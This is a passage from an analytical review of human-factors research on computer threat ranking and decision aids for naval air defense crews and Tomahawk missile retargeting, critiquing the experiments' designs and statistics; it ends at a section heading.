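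Of the officers' six cues, only altitude is also among the five criteria that Taşdemir and Atan found most often in published methods. Most of the six help establish what an aircraft is, which fits what Rummel heard about identity and intent. Distance and speed came later, although many threat formulas start with them. However, the officers' weights reflect which cues they habitually use, and a cue that people use early and often may still be a poor predictor of an attack.

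Participants seemed to start by guessing an aircraft's type, such as a commercial airliner. Each type had what the researchers call a template, which is a set of relevant cues with an expected range of values for each and a starting threat rating. For an airliner, the expected altitude might be 20,000 feet or more. Participants then went through the cues in a fairly fixed order, apparently considering some of them together, such as origin and the identification reply.

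Participants fitted conflicting data into the template they already had, and the researchers found no sign that they changed templates. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, participants explained it by naming another cause or by suggesting something the aircraft might plausibly be trying to do. An officer might, for instance, attribute an airliner's missing reply to a broken transponder. Participants did not necessarily ignore the unexpected data in the other 64% of cases, because one unexpected value among the first six cues was often enough to change the threat rating, even while the template stayed the same.

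An officer who keeps his template may be right, since most airliners that do something odd are still airliners. But he risks accepting several odd facts one at a time without asking whether they together suggest a different kind of aircraft. Participants did respond more to particular cues than to the overall pattern.

### From habits to a program

Liebhaber turned these findings into a model and then a program. As Liebhaber and Feher describe it, the model works in five steps:

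1. It starts with a template for the type of aircraft, including a starting threat rating on a scale from 1 to 7. The studies did not cover how people choose or build the template.
2. It compares the six main cues with the template. Any value outside the expected range lowers the "fit", which starts at 100%, by the weight of that cue.
3. It moves the threat rating up or down according to how threatening each value is. In coastal waters, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8.
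4. If all six values are as expected, it stops.
5. Otherwise it continues with the other cues in the template. Expected values raise the fit again and unexpected ones lower it further. The calculation ends when the fit is back at 100% or no cues remain.

The fourth step saves effort, but it can lead the program to raise one aircraft's rating for its speed and not another's at the same speed. Suppose that an airliner's starting rating is 1.5 and that two aircraft are flying at 500 knots. The first matches the airliner template on all six main cues, so the program stops before checking speed, and the rating stays at 1.5 if none of the six has changed it. The second is identical except that it is at 9,000 feet, which adds, say, 1.0. The program therefore goes on to check speed and adds another 1.8, for a total of 4.3.

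An attacker who matched an airliner on the first six cues would therefore keep a low rating no matter how he maneuvered, because maneuvers are among the later cues. Matching all six would be hard, since they include origin and intelligence reports. But one of Rummel's officers warned that an enemy with good intelligence could teach a fighter pilot to fake an airliner's flight profile.

The researchers compared the program's threat ratings with those of 17 experienced participants in one of the earlier experiments. The correlation was 0.708, so the two sets of ratings shared about half their variation. Liebhaber and Feher report that the program's performance was within the range of variation among the human experts. The p-value of 0.022 suggests that the comparison used about ten tracks. If so, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93. A correlation across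 all the tracks also does not show how often the program and the participants would have ranked the same track first.

The comparison measures the program's agreement with people, who may be wrong. The program gave enemy tracks higher ratings on average than friendly ones, as people had in the earlier studies. This is some evidence that the ratings follow the real danger, but the program could still badly misjudge an individual aircraft.

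### The guidelines for a display

Liebhaber and Feher's guidelines divide the display into a threat window, which opens when someone selects a track, and a priority list. The list shows each track's number, bearing, aircraft type and threat rating, with the most threatening track at the top. It resembles the lists of important contacts that crews were keeping by hand. It omits the intent guesses, next action and permitted delay that were in the 1995 draft, so it ranks threats without recommending a response.

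Air defense officers told the researchers in 2001 that a number makes a threat rating look more precise than it is, and that three levels were enough. The guidelines therefore recommend the words "high", "medium" and "low", although the program calculates ratings from 1 to 7. Experiments on numerical and graphical probabilities also influenced this choice. The priority list brings back some of the false precision. In the frigate example, the nearly tied tracks 4102 and 4103 would presumably both be "high", but the list still has to put one above the other.

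The threat window lists every cue in order of importance, with its value. A bar to the left of a value shows how much it raised the threat rating, and a bar to the right shows how much it lowered the rating. An officer can see at a glance that, for example, low altitude raised the rating a lot and a nearby air route lowered it slightly. Ozkan (2004) had a similar aim in *Autonomous Agent-Based Simulation of a Model Simulating the Human Air-Threat Assessment Process*. Ozkan, who had been an air warfare officer in the Turkish Navy, built a simulation of an officer's reasoning that shows the user the reasons for its predictions.

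The window also shows a history of the threat rating, which the officers had requested. Much of the support for these details comes from conversations with officers, and Liebhaber and Feher call for a usability study.

### Matching people and correcting them

Liebhaber and Feher want a system's priority list to closely match the lists people make. They also want the system to protect its users from anchoring, framing (being swayed by how a choice is worded) and confirmation bias (favoring evidence for what one already believes). These aims can conflict. If officers tend to fit odd facts into the template they started with, a program that imitates them will do the same, and its list will match the judgment an officer is using it to check.

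There are still good reasons to want a match. Officers are more likely to use a list whose order makes sense to them, and three of Rummel's eleven officers doubted they would use the prototype much. A program can also apply an expert's usual rules to every track, including those a tired or busy officer hasn't looked at yet. That would catch oversights, though it wouldn't correct errors in the rules.

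Liebhaber and Feher acknowledge that listing cues in the order people prefer won't stop them from relying on the first few. They hope to reduce this bias with the bars, since a short bar beside a prominent cue shows that the program gives it little weight. This would help an officer who gives origin more weight than the program does. But the program's weights came from people like him, and if its weight for origin were also too high, the bar would be long and wouldn't correct him.

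The bars also appear only after an officer selects a track, and he has little reason to select one near the bottom of the list. If the system mistakes an attacker for an airliner and ranks it low, the officer is less likely to open the window that shows the evidence against that rank. Showing all the evidence therefore protects him better against a false alarm at the top of the list than against a missed threat at the bottom.

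Designers could also judge a list by how well it identifies attackers in a simulator, where the scenario's writer knows which aircraft will attack. They could keep the officers' rules that pick out attackers and change the ones that don't. The resulting list would match officers' judgments less closely, and designers would have to explain the differences on the display.

### The order of evidence and the order of tracks

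The order in which facts arrive can also affect an officer's judgment. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence*, Adelman and Bresnick (1995) used simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas, to test officers who operated the Army's Patriot surface-to-air missile system. The officers received the same information in different orders, and under certain conditions the order changed how they identified aircraft and which engagement actions they took.

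In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, Adelman reports such effects for individuals and two-person teams. His explanation is that the context leads experienced people to reinterpret the same fact. If they can explain away the latest fact, the earlier ones have more influence, which psychologists call a primacy effect. Otherwise, the latest fact has more influence, which is a recency effect. Suppose an aircraft gives a civil reply and then starts to descend. An officer might decide that it is landing and keep thinking of it as an airliner. If the aircraft were far from any airport, he would find that harder to believe, and the descent might change his mind.

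This fits well with what Liebhaber's participants did when they accounted for unexpected data. It also suggests that the order of information would affect Navy officers' judgments, and Liebhaber and Feher cite a 2001 paper by Perrin, Barnett, Walrath and Grossman as evidence that it does. They use these findings to support listing cues from most to least important. But cues listed together on a screen differ from reports that arrive minutes apart, because the officer can read the cues in any order and reread them.

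The Patriot experiments varied the order in which officers learned facts about an aircraft, whereas a priority list affects which aircraft an officer examines first. An officer could open track 4103 before track 4102 and still read the facts about each in the same order. The experiments therefore do not show that officers are too suspicious of the track at the top of a list.

An officer who sees a track's rank before anything else about it could still treat the rank as evidence. If he first reads that the track is at the top of the list and rated high, he might take its civil reply for a trick, though he might have questioned the rank if he had seen the reply first.

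## Simulator experiments with naval crews

By 1996 the Navy had tested a working version of the TADMUS prototype with crews. *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes an experiment with eight pairs of expert officers, each made up of a commanding officer and a tactical action officer. Every pair went through four scenarios in a simulated combat information center, two with only their usual displays and two with the prototype as well, so the researchers could compare each pair's performance with and without it. The order of scenarios and displays varied between pairs so that practice would not favor one condition. Everyone trained on both sets of displays and did two practice runs first.

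The scenarios were peacekeeping missions near a coast. Many tracks needed attention within a short time, and the identity and intent of many were unclear.

### The prototype's seven windows

The priority list was only one part of what the crews received.

| Window | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Track Summary | Current data on the selected track |
| Track Profile | The track's altitude and range over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's |
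| Response Manager | Planned actions against the track and the best times for them |
| Basis for Assessment | Evidence for and against the machine's threat assessment, and the assumptions behind it |
| Comparison to Norms | Colored squares showing how well the track fitted a template for known threats |
| Track Priority List | The most important tracks in order |
| Alerts List | Recent events that might need attention |

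The designers decided that the prototype should not filter the data or process them heavily, and should leave as many decisions as possible to the officers. They drew on Kaempf, Wolf and Miller's 1993 study of 14 real incidents, which Hutchins and colleagues summarize. Of the 183 decisions in those incidents, 103 were about what was happening and 80 were about what to do. Officers made about 87% of their assessments by recognizing a familiar pattern. When they chose an action, they compared several options in only about 5% of cases. An officer who works this way has little use for a ranked menu of responses, but needs to see quickly which track to look at and what it has been doing.

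### What changed with the prototype

At set times in each scenario, the researchers asked the crew which tracks were of greatest tactical interest, then compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the prototype, crews named significantly more of the critical tracks early and midway through the scenario. Late in the scenario there was no clear difference. Morrison and colleagues suggest that by then the critical tracks may have been obvious on any display. Recognizing them earlier still matters because the crew has more ways to respond while an aircraft is far away.

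Crews with the prototype were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats. They sent warnings and illuminated tracks with radar about as often as without it. Several of the experts who scored the runs doubted that more warnings would have been better, since a warning or a radar beam can provoke a pilot who meant no harm.

These results are mostly relevant to the kind of mistake made aboard the Stark, where the crew failed to defend against a real attacker. They provide little evidence about the kind made aboard the Vincennes, because Morrison and colleagues do not report how many friendly or neutral aircraft crews wrongly engaged. The officers rated the Basis for Assessment window highly for avoiding such engagements, but these ratings show only that they expected it to help.

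The crews talked less when they had the prototype. In particular, they exchanged less sensor data by voice, presumably because they could read it on the screen. The effect on clarifying messages, which made up about a fifth of the total, is less clear. According to the paper's abstract, crews sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the tactical situation, but the results section reports no difference in clarifying messages as a category, only a change in their subjects. A smaller share was about speed and altitude, electronic emissions, or the overall tactical picture. Crews still had to ask where a track was on the map and how it had responded to a warning, which the prototype did not show.

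The sample of eight crews is small, and the statistics may make the results look firmer than they are. For the drop in sensor data exchanged by voice, the paper reports a t value of 2.16 with 15 degrees of freedom. The t value compares an average difference with its likely error, and here it had to exceed 2.13 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Fifteen degrees of freedom imply sixteen pairs of measurements, so the analysis probably counted each crew twice, even though two measurements from the same crew tend to be similar. With one average per crew, the threshold would have been about 2.36.

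### How much the priority list contributed

None of these results can be attributed to the priority list alone, because all seven windows were introduced together. Morrison and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to assess each window's contribution objectively. A further condition with the other six windows but no list would have isolated the list's effect.

Once a minute, experts noted whether each officer was attending to the prototype. On average, officers were doing so in 66% of the samples. Captains and tactical action officers both mostly used the Track Summary, the Track Profile and the Response Manager, though captains looked at relative priorities more than tactical action officers did. This suggests that the ranked threat list played a modest role, but an officer can read its top line in a second or two, and observations a minute apart would miss many such glances.

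The early identification of critical tracks is the result most likely to be partly due to the list, but it is also the hardest to interpret. An officer asked to name the most important tracks could have read some of them off the list, which would bring his answers closer to the experts' even if his own understanding had not improved. The gain would still be useful on a ship if the list was right.

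The experiment compared crews with and without the prototype but did not vary whether the prototype's priorities were correct, so it can't show what a crew would do with a list that put the wrong track first. The time crews spent looking at the prototype also doesn't measure how much they checked its conclusions, because some windows showed evidence and others showed the conclusions themselves.

Afterwards, officers often asked for a longer, more graphic priority list and the ability to override the machine's priorities. Morrison and colleagues infer that officers reason in stages, first reaching an intermediate conclusion, such as a track's priority, and then interpreting other data in light of it. If so, officers could anchor on a computed priority, and they would override it only if they already doubted it.

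In the next version of the prototype, the designers turned the list into a row of buttons along the bottom of the screen, with the highest priority on the left. Each button showed a track's identity and movement, so an officer could follow the main tracks without selecting them. The buttons moved when the order changed. Frequent reordering is otherwise a nuisance, but the designers expected the motion to draw attention away from a track on which an officer had become fixated. This would work less well with a weaving aircraft, whose button might keep changing places for no important reason.

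### Dimming the less threatening aircraft

A later Navy experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of machine prioritization, because it changed how the map showed aircraft instead of adding a set of windows. In *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (St. John, Manes and colleagues, 2004), 27 Navy experts monitored a crowded airspace and took defensive action against significant threats. An algorithm continuously rated every aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. The experts also used a baseline display without dimming for comparison. St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) reported the experiment at greater length under the same title.

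Dimming improved the timeliness of responses to threatening aircraft by 25%. If this means responses took a quarter less time, a 40-second response would take 30 seconds, and an aircraft at 480 knots covers about 1.3 nautical miles in the ten seconds saved. The benefit was largest for threats near the edges of the display, where users are probably slower to look. Of the 27 participants, 25 preferred the display with dimming.

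With dimming, users seem to have reached much the same judgments about which aircraft were dangerous, but sooner. The 2004 paper reports that dimming did not affect which aircraft users judged to be significantly threatening, and the 2005 article reports very little effect. This is reassuring about missed threats overall, but it does not show how often users caught a threat that the algorithm had wrongly dimmed. If the algorithm rarely made this error, users could have missed most of the wrongly dimmed threats without much effect on the overall result. A wrongly dimmed aircraft at the edge of the map would be the hardest to notice, because users gained most there from having threats stand out.

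In *Getting Back Up to Speed*, St. John and Smallman (2006) describe the algorithm's rules as relatively simple and attribute the improvement to easier searching, because fading the less threatening symbols made the others stand out. *Visual Search and Decluttering in Tactical Situation Displays* supports this explanation. In that study, fifteen Air Force pilots searched a tactical display faster and more accurately when the researchers reduced clutter, whether by dimming symbols, shrinking them, turning them into dots or removing them. The Navy result may therefore come partly from a less cluttered map and only partly from the algorithm's assessment of threats. These effects are hard to separate because dimming only some aircraft requires a way to choose which ones.

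### A ranking with two levels

Dimming ranks aircraft in only two levels. The computer leaves aircraft with threat values above a cutoff bright and dims the rest. The display does not rank aircraft within either group.

A full ranking of the five tracks in the frigate example orders all ten possible pairs. A display with two bright tracks and three dimmed ones orders only six, because it ranks each bright track above each dimmed one. It does not order 4102 and 4103, which are nearly tied. These two could trade places several times a minute on a ranked list while both stayed bright on the map.

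How well dimming works depends on the cutoff. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes an associated experiment that compared two dimmed displays with a standard one, and a medium cutoff with a high one. The overall gain of 25% does not show which cutoff served users better, but the frigate example shows why the choice matters. Its tracks have threat values of 6.1, 5.9, 2.9, 2.1 and 1.4, and the cutoffs below are invented.

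| Cutoff | Bright tracks | Dimmed tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4102, 4103, 4105 | 4104, 4101 |
| 4.0 | 4102, 4103 | 4105, 4104, 4101 |
| 6.0 | 4102 | 4103, 4105, 4104, 4101 |

A cutoff of 4.0 falls in a wide gap between threat values, so a small error in those values would not change which tracks go dim. With a cutoff of 6.0, track 4103 goes dim because its threat value is 0.1 too low, and the officer in effect gets a single recommendation. A higher cutoff leaves fewer bright symbols to search but relies more heavily on the threat values, so a threat that the machine underrates is more likely to go dim.

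The dimmed tracks stay on the map at any cutoff, whereas a filtered list would leave them out. An officer could therefore see track 4105 turn toward the ship before the algorithm raised its rating.

### Why the users kept checking

St. John and colleagues found that the 27 users of the dimming aid "appropriately distrusted and spot-checked" the algorithm's assessments, yet still responded faster. This shows that an aid can save time even when its users don't accept everything it does. It also contradicts the claim that operators always stop checking once a machine has sorted the tracks.

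But users who spot-check look at only some aircraft, so they may still be checking less. Suppose 20 aircraft are dim and a user opens five at random. If the algorithm is wrong about one of the 20, he has a 25% chance of finding it. If it is wrong about five, he has an 81% chance of finding at least one. Spot checks are therefore much better at exposing an unreliable algorithm than at catching a reliable one's rare mistake. Experienced users presumably don't choose at random, and would do better if they picked aircraft that were behaving oddly.

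Unaided users also miss many changes. St. John and Smallman cite laboratory versions of the air defense task in which users with only a map missed 30% of significant changes while monitoring continuously, and up to 48% of the changes that happened during interruptions of 30 or 120 seconds. In another study they cite, people overestimated their own ability to notice changes and underestimated how much automatic detection would help. An officer who ignores the aid and watches everything himself may wrongly believe he is checking thoroughly. St. John and Smallman argue that even a simple aid can free time for more scanning, in which case users might check more with it than without it. The 2004 dimming paper reports that attention to threats increased, but this supports only part of the claim, because the extra scanning would also have to cover the dimmed aircraft.

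Several features of the experiment could have encouraged checking, but it was not designed to separate their effects, so their relative importance is a matter of judgment.

Expertise is an obvious possible explanation. People with air defense experience know what an attacker might look like and can recognize a rating that makes no sense. They may also have been familiar with cruder aids, such as the shipboard priority lists that some of Rummel's officers had stopped using. But all the users were experienced, so there were no novices to compare them with to see whether expertise made the difference.

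The algorithm's mistakes were also fairly easy to see. A user who noticed a faint symbol heading straight for the ship had a reason to look closer and could do so without leaving the map. Checking probably took little more than selecting a symbol. On a ship, confirming a track's identity may require a radio call or another aircraft to fly out and look. The same officer might be much less inclined to check if each check took two minutes.

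The lack of a single top item may have mattered just as much. When several aircraft are bright, the user has to compare them himself to decide which to deal with first. Once he is opening tracks to do that, opening a faint one takes little more effort. With a ranked list, he can accept the top item without opening any tracks. If this explanation is right, the spot-checking result applies more to dimmed maps than to ranked lists, and users should spot-check less when a very high cutoff leaves few aircraft bright.

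The simulator itself may have contributed, because participants who know that researchers are evaluating an algorithm may look for faults that they might not look for after months of routine watches in which it has always seemed right. An experiment could test these explanations by showing the same users the same threat values, once as a ranked list and once as a dimmed map, and recording every track they opened. It could then repeat the comparison with slower checks or less experienced users.

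### Later studies

Few public simulator studies since 2015 appear to vary how threats are prioritized for naval or ground air defense crews. Secrecy may be part of the reason. SERC's *Addressing Challenges of Human AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (2025), a set of slides from an American systems engineering research center, recommends preparing scenarios at three levels of secrecy: an open one about disaster relief, a restricted one about defending a base with hypothetical Navy resources, and a classified level for scenarios from the Navy's own schools. Results from the scenarios most like air defense would therefore be the least likely to become public.

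Finding participants is also difficult. The slides recommend balancing their number against their expertise, and for Navy purposes the preferred participants are active-duty personnel who know the job. Of the two Navy experiments above, one had 16 officers and the other had 27 users. With groups this small, researchers can detect a large average improvement but would struggle to measure how people respond to rare machine errors.

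*INCOMMANDS TDP* (McFadden, 2011) is a guide to designing and evaluating decision aids for the command teams of Canada's Halifax class frigates, including aids for threat evaluation and weapon assignment. Its guidance on choosing measures would help researchers planning simulator experiments avoid relying on officers' opinions alone.

An Australian report, *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, reviews an algorithm for prioritizing threats to a ship. The algorithm is meant to give officers options to consider alongside their own priorities, much as some of Rummel's officers planned to use the TADMUS list. The software still needed a graphical interface, so it was not ready for a test of how crews would use it.

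Schulze, Gallant and colleagues had 35 participants assess threats in a simulated maritime task. The participants worked without Cognitive Shadow, an AI aid the researchers plan to add, so their results provide a baseline for measuring its effect. Cognitive Shadow learns how an expert makes judgments and estimates how reliable its own answers are. Users could use these estimates to decide which of its ratings most need checking.

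## The Tomahawk retargeting experiments

In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain report a smaller experiment that controlled whether the machine was right, which neither of the Navy simulator experiments did. They had 64 students choose a missile with and without a computed ranking, and made the top-ranked missile the wrong choice for half of them. The missiles were Tomahawks, which attack targets on land, so the experiment covers weapon assignment but not threat evaluation. It is still unusually close to a direct comparison of a ranked list with a filtered one, because both versions of the display showed the same missiles and only one graded them.

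### Redirecting a missile in flight

The Tomahawk is a cruise missile that the US Navy can fire at targets about 1,000 miles away. Controllers could not redirect earlier versions after launch. The newer Tactical Tomahawk can accept a different target in flight, and the Navy also wanted it to be able to circle over an area until a target appeared. A strike could involve as many as 128 missiles. If a new target emerged during the strike, such as a surface-to-air missile launcher whose position was unknown until it began transmitting, a controller would have to decide which missile to divert.

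When the research began, no such controllers existed. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* explains that this is awkward for designers because their usual methods depend on an established job and people who already do it. Retargeting had no experts to copy, whereas Liebhaber could base a threat program on the habits of air defense personnel. The job now exists, and Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* (2015) covers a test intended to show that controllers at several fleet headquarters could redirect several missiles at once.

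An invented example shows what the controller has to weigh. A launcher has just started transmitting, and five missiles are in the air.

| Missile | Enough fuel | Suitable warhead | Minutes to the launcher | Priority of its original target | Minutes it can still circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | Yes | Yes | 6 | Low | 40 |
| L | Yes | Yes | 9 | Medium | 10 |
| M | Yes | Yes | 14 | Low | 25 |
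| N | No | Yes | Out of reach | Low | 0 |
| P | Yes | No | 8 | High | 30 |

Missile N can't reach the launcher, and missile P has the wrong warhead. Anyone applying the same rules to the same data would eliminate both. Of the other three, K looks best because it arrives first and its original target is unimportant.

Now suppose an intelligence agency expects a second launcher to appear nearby in half an hour. K is the only suitable missile that could still be circling then, so the controller might do better to hold it back and divert L or M. L would arrive five minutes sooner, but diverting M would leave a less important target uncovered. The choice between them depends on how soon the first launcher is likely to move, which the table doesn't show.

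### Filtering and choosing

Cummings and Guerlain separated these two kinds of work with a decision ladder, a diagram that Rasmussen introduced in 1976. It shows the steps in a decision and what the decision maker knows after each one. A person can skip steps, for example when a superior orders the use of a particular missile. A person can also skip steps that a computer takes over, and the diagram then shows what the person won't know as a result.

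A computer can find the missiles that have enough fuel and the right warhead without depriving the controller of information he will need later. Searching 128 missiles by hand would overwhelm him. Cummings and Guerlain therefore considered the search suitable for level 7 on the ten-step scale of automation, at which the computer does the work and then informs the person. If the computer also picks the best missiles, the controller may never learn the tradeoffs between them. He may also have information the computer lacks, such as a prediction of a second launcher.

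They argue that programmers generally can't build that kind of prediction into an algorithm. A designer could add a field for expected targets so that the program could hold a missile back for one. But someone would have to enter the prediction in time, and the next relevant fact might be of a kind the designer hadn't provided a field for.

Filtering is also less distinct from choosing than it appears on the ladder. In one of their examples, the computer might not know that a missile's communications are failing. If the failure is bad enough, the missile can't receive a new target and shouldn't be a candidate. So the filter can be wrong for the same reason as the ranking, although its rules are simpler.

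### The paper experiment

The researchers tested the ranking before building any software. Seventy students from a University of Virginia class on human-machine interfaces trained for about an hour and a half, including a slide presentation and six practice sessions. They then took a quiz on the symbols and reading the display. Six did poorly and could not continue, which left 64.

Each student did two trials about five minutes apart. Each trial began with a spoken briefing on the scenario, while a projector at the front of the classroom showed a map of the missiles and targets. The student circled an answer on a printed sheet with a decision matrix. Fellow students timed the decision with stopwatches.

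The matrix had a row for each missile and a column for each target, with the new target's column in red. A shaded cell marked the missile's current target. A time in parentheses meant that the missile could go to that target, and showed how long the controller had left to decide. An empty cell meant that it could not, so the impossible pairings were already filtered out on every sheet.

In one of the two trials, the sheet had a circle beside each missile that could be sent to the new target. A black circle meant the best fit and a white circle a poor one. The algorithm behind the circles used the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could loiter. In the published example, the circles rank three candidates. Students saw the missiles in the same rows with or without the circles.

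For half of the students, the algorithm's recommendation was wrong because of intelligence it could not take into account. The researchers varied which display came first so that practice would not favor either one.

Students decided significantly faster with the circles (F(1, 62) = 37.1, p < .001). With other effects set aside, the display accounted for about 37% of the variation within the students' pairs of times, which is a large effect. The paper does not report how many seconds faster they were. Students took about as long when the recommendation was wrong as when it was right.

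Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays (p = .222). When students used the circles, they were significantly less accurate if the recommendation was wrong than if it was right (p = .024). Cummings and Guerlain took this as a sign that the circles induced automation bias.

### What the two accuracy results can support

Both accuracy results come from the McNemar test, which compares two yes-or-no results from the same people. It uses only the people who were right once and wrong once, and checks whether they were right more often under one condition than the other. The test suits the overall comparison because every student answered once with the circles and once without them.

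That comparison's p-value of .222 is poor evidence that the circles made no difference to accuracy, because the test could easily have missed a real difference. Suppose 12 students had been right only without the circles and six had been right only with them. The class would have given six fewer right answers with the circles, but the p-value would be about .24. The comparison also combines students who had good advice with students who had bad advice. If the circles had led to four more right answers in one half of the class and eight fewer in the other, the overall result would show a loss of only four.

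The second comparison has a different problem. Each student had only one trial with circles, with either right or wrong advice, so the two sets of answers came from different people and can't be paired, as the McNemar test requires. Cummings and Guerlain say they chose the test because each variable had two values, but tests for separate groups, such as Fisher's exact test, also handle two-valued variables. They may have compared each student's answer under wrong advice with his own unaided answer, which would be a proper use of the test, but their text describes a comparison of wrong advice with right advice.

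The result might well still be significant under the correct test. With hypothetical counts of 28 and 20 right answers in two groups of 32, Fisher's test would give a p-value of about .04. But the reported p-value alone doesn't show how far apart the actual groups were.

### Bias or a harder problem

Even a reliable difference between the two halves would not establish its cause. Students with wrong advice also had an extra piece of intelligence to work into the decision, and they might have made more mistakes for that reason, with or without circles.

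Testing this would require giving the same intelligence to people without the circles. Cummings and Guerlain do not say whether their unaided trials included that intelligence.

| | Without circles | With circles |
|---|---|---|
| No conflicting intelligence | Ordinary problem | Right advice |
| Conflicting intelligence | Not clear whether any student did this | Wrong advice |

Suppose again that 28 of 32 students chose correctly with right advice and 20 of 32 with wrong advice. If 20 of 32 had also chosen correctly with the intelligence and no circles, the circles would have done no harm, and the intelligence would explain the whole drop. If 27 had chosen correctly without the circles, the circles would have reduced the number of correct choices by seven. The published comparison uses only the right-hand column of the table, so it would be the same in both cases.

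The decision times are some evidence against the harder problem as an explanation. Students who noticed the conflict and tried to resolve it should have taken longer than students with nothing to resolve. But the students who faced a conflict did not take significantly longer, as one would expect if many of them looked at the black circle and gave the intelligence little thought. This evidence isn't strong, because times vary a lot between people and each half had only 32 students. Some students may also have seen the conflict and quickly guessed.

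Knowing which wrong missile the students chose would help show whether they had followed the advice. With three candidates, students who were merely confused should have spread their errors over the two wrong missiles, while those who followed the advice should nearly all have chosen the one with the black circle. But a student who read the sheet and forgot the intelligence might also have chosen that missile, because it scores well on arrival time and priority, so the unaided group would still be necessary.

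Because the researchers measured only times and answers, they also couldn't distinguish anchoring from reduced checking. If the intelligence came in the spoken briefing, memory could have affected the results too, because students had to remember the intelligence but could still see the circles.

Cummings and Guerlain define automation bias as a belief that computer solutions are always correct, but they did not ask the students what they believed. They acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect, and they conclude that the aid should be redesigned or left out.

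### Students, paper and two trials

The participants were undergraduates, and no real missiles were at stake. They were taking a class on human-machine interfaces, so some may have been more alert to bad automation than other people would be.

Cummings and Guerlain defend the paper version by citing a 2002 study that found rough prototypes and working software give similar usability results. That suggests a paper test can show whether people can read the matrix, but people may rely on advice differently when missiles are moving and time to decide is running out.

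The students had only two trials, which gave them almost no chance to learn how good the circles were. A controller might check the ranking more carefully than the students did after seeing it fail, or less carefully after seeing it succeed a hundred times, so the direction of the resulting error isn't obvious.

Accounts of the experiment also differ. Cummings and Guerlain put the matrix without circles at level 1 of the automation scale and the matrix with circles at level 2. Level 1 means no help from the computer, but the computer had already removed the impossible missiles, which is closer to level 3. Elsewhere in the same paper, they put recommending the three best missiles at level 4. Cummings's separate 2004 account of the automation bias finding uses different level numbers and describes the groups differently. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*,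 Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan cite that account when they describe an aid that recommended "a single course of action", although the printed example graded three missiles. A reader who knows only the later version could think the experiment tested a single recommendation, when it compared a filtered list with the same list plus grades.

### Taking the ranking out

Cummings and Guerlain decided to leave the ranking out of their next prototype, a working simulation. The computer would still find the candidate missiles and fill in the matrix, but the controller would choose among the missiles without a recommendation. The researchers planned to reconsider a ranking after seeing how people chose in the simulation.

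They presented this as the cautious option for a new kind of weapon control, and the argument for it is stronger than the evidence for the bias. A redirected missile costs about a million dollars and destroys what it hits. The test had not shown that the ranking improved accuracy, and there was some sign that it led people to make mistakes.

The time that the circles had saved was lost. A ranking's value depends partly on how often it is wrong, and the experiment was designed so that it was wrong half the time. If, for example, controllers chose correctly 80% of the time without a ranking, 90% with a right one and 60% with a wrong one, they would be more accurate with the ranking as long as it was wrong less than a third of the time. A ranking that was wrong one time in ten would raise accuracy to 87% and also save time. But the errors would be concentrated in cases where controllers have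 information that the computer lacks, and the Navy would be keeping controllers to handle those cases.

The matrix also makes a missile's exclusion easier to notice than it would be on a list that left the missile out. A missile that fails the filter keeps its row but has an empty cell in the red column, so a controller who expected to see it among the candidates can notice that it is missing. He can't tell from the empty cell whether the reason was fuel, warhead or a mistake in the data.

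### The matrix in a working simulator

*The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes tests of the resulting simulator with 42 Navy participants. One screen showed a map and a time bar with launch times, impact times and remaining fuel. The other showed the decision matrix and a chat box for messages from superiors, other people and the missiles.

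The chat box also measured participants' workload and situation awareness. It occasionally displayed a question, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed or which missile could reach a particular target soonest. Busy participants took longer to answer, so response time indicated workload, while accuracy indicated situation awareness. Workload was higher during retargeting than during monitoring. It also rose with the complexity of the scenario and the number of missiles, while overall performance fell.

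Cummings and colleagues report that performance was significantly worse with 16 missiles than with eight or 12, whether a new target appeared every four minutes or every two. They note that air traffic control studies had found a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. If 16 is near the limit for one person, a strike with 128 missiles would need at least eight controllers, or a computer that did much more of the work.

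The limit on how many missiles one person can handle may be less firm than earlier estimates suggested. Jones and Guerlain (2004), in *Measuring the effectiveness of a "decision matrix" for missile retargeting decisions*, tested 42 University of Virginia students with 8, 12 or 16 missiles, with or without the matrix. They concluded that the matrix was useful, but their results did not confirm the earlier estimates, possibly because students and Navy personnel have different limits.

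The accounts of situation awareness also seem to conflict. Cummings and colleagues report that situation awareness was significantly worse with 16 missiles, while Cummings reports no significant differences between workload levels. Both could be true if Cummings's "workload" means how often new targets appeared. Cummings suggests that the questions may not have been sensitive enough, or that the chat box used to measure situation awareness may have distracted some people from the situation.

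The chat messages distracted participants from the missiles. The researchers had told them repeatedly that retargeting came first and that chat was the least important task, but many answered all their messages before turning to an urgent retargeting problem. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after the simulator had announced a retargeting situation. Chatty participants had lower overall scores (correlation −0.292, p = .008).

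This correlation accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. The p-value corresponds to about 82 measurements from the 42 people, so the analysis probably counted most people twice. With one measurement each, the same correlation would have a p-value of about .06. Cummings calls the analysis exploratory because she noticed the behavior only during the experiment.

None of these simulator studies included a ranking. Jones and Guerlain's result supports having the matrix, but it doesn't show whether people choose better from it with or without grades beside the candidates. The chat finding could support either design, because a controller who starts late on a retargeting problem would benefit most from a quick answer but would have the least time to catch an error in it.

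### Planning a strike before launch

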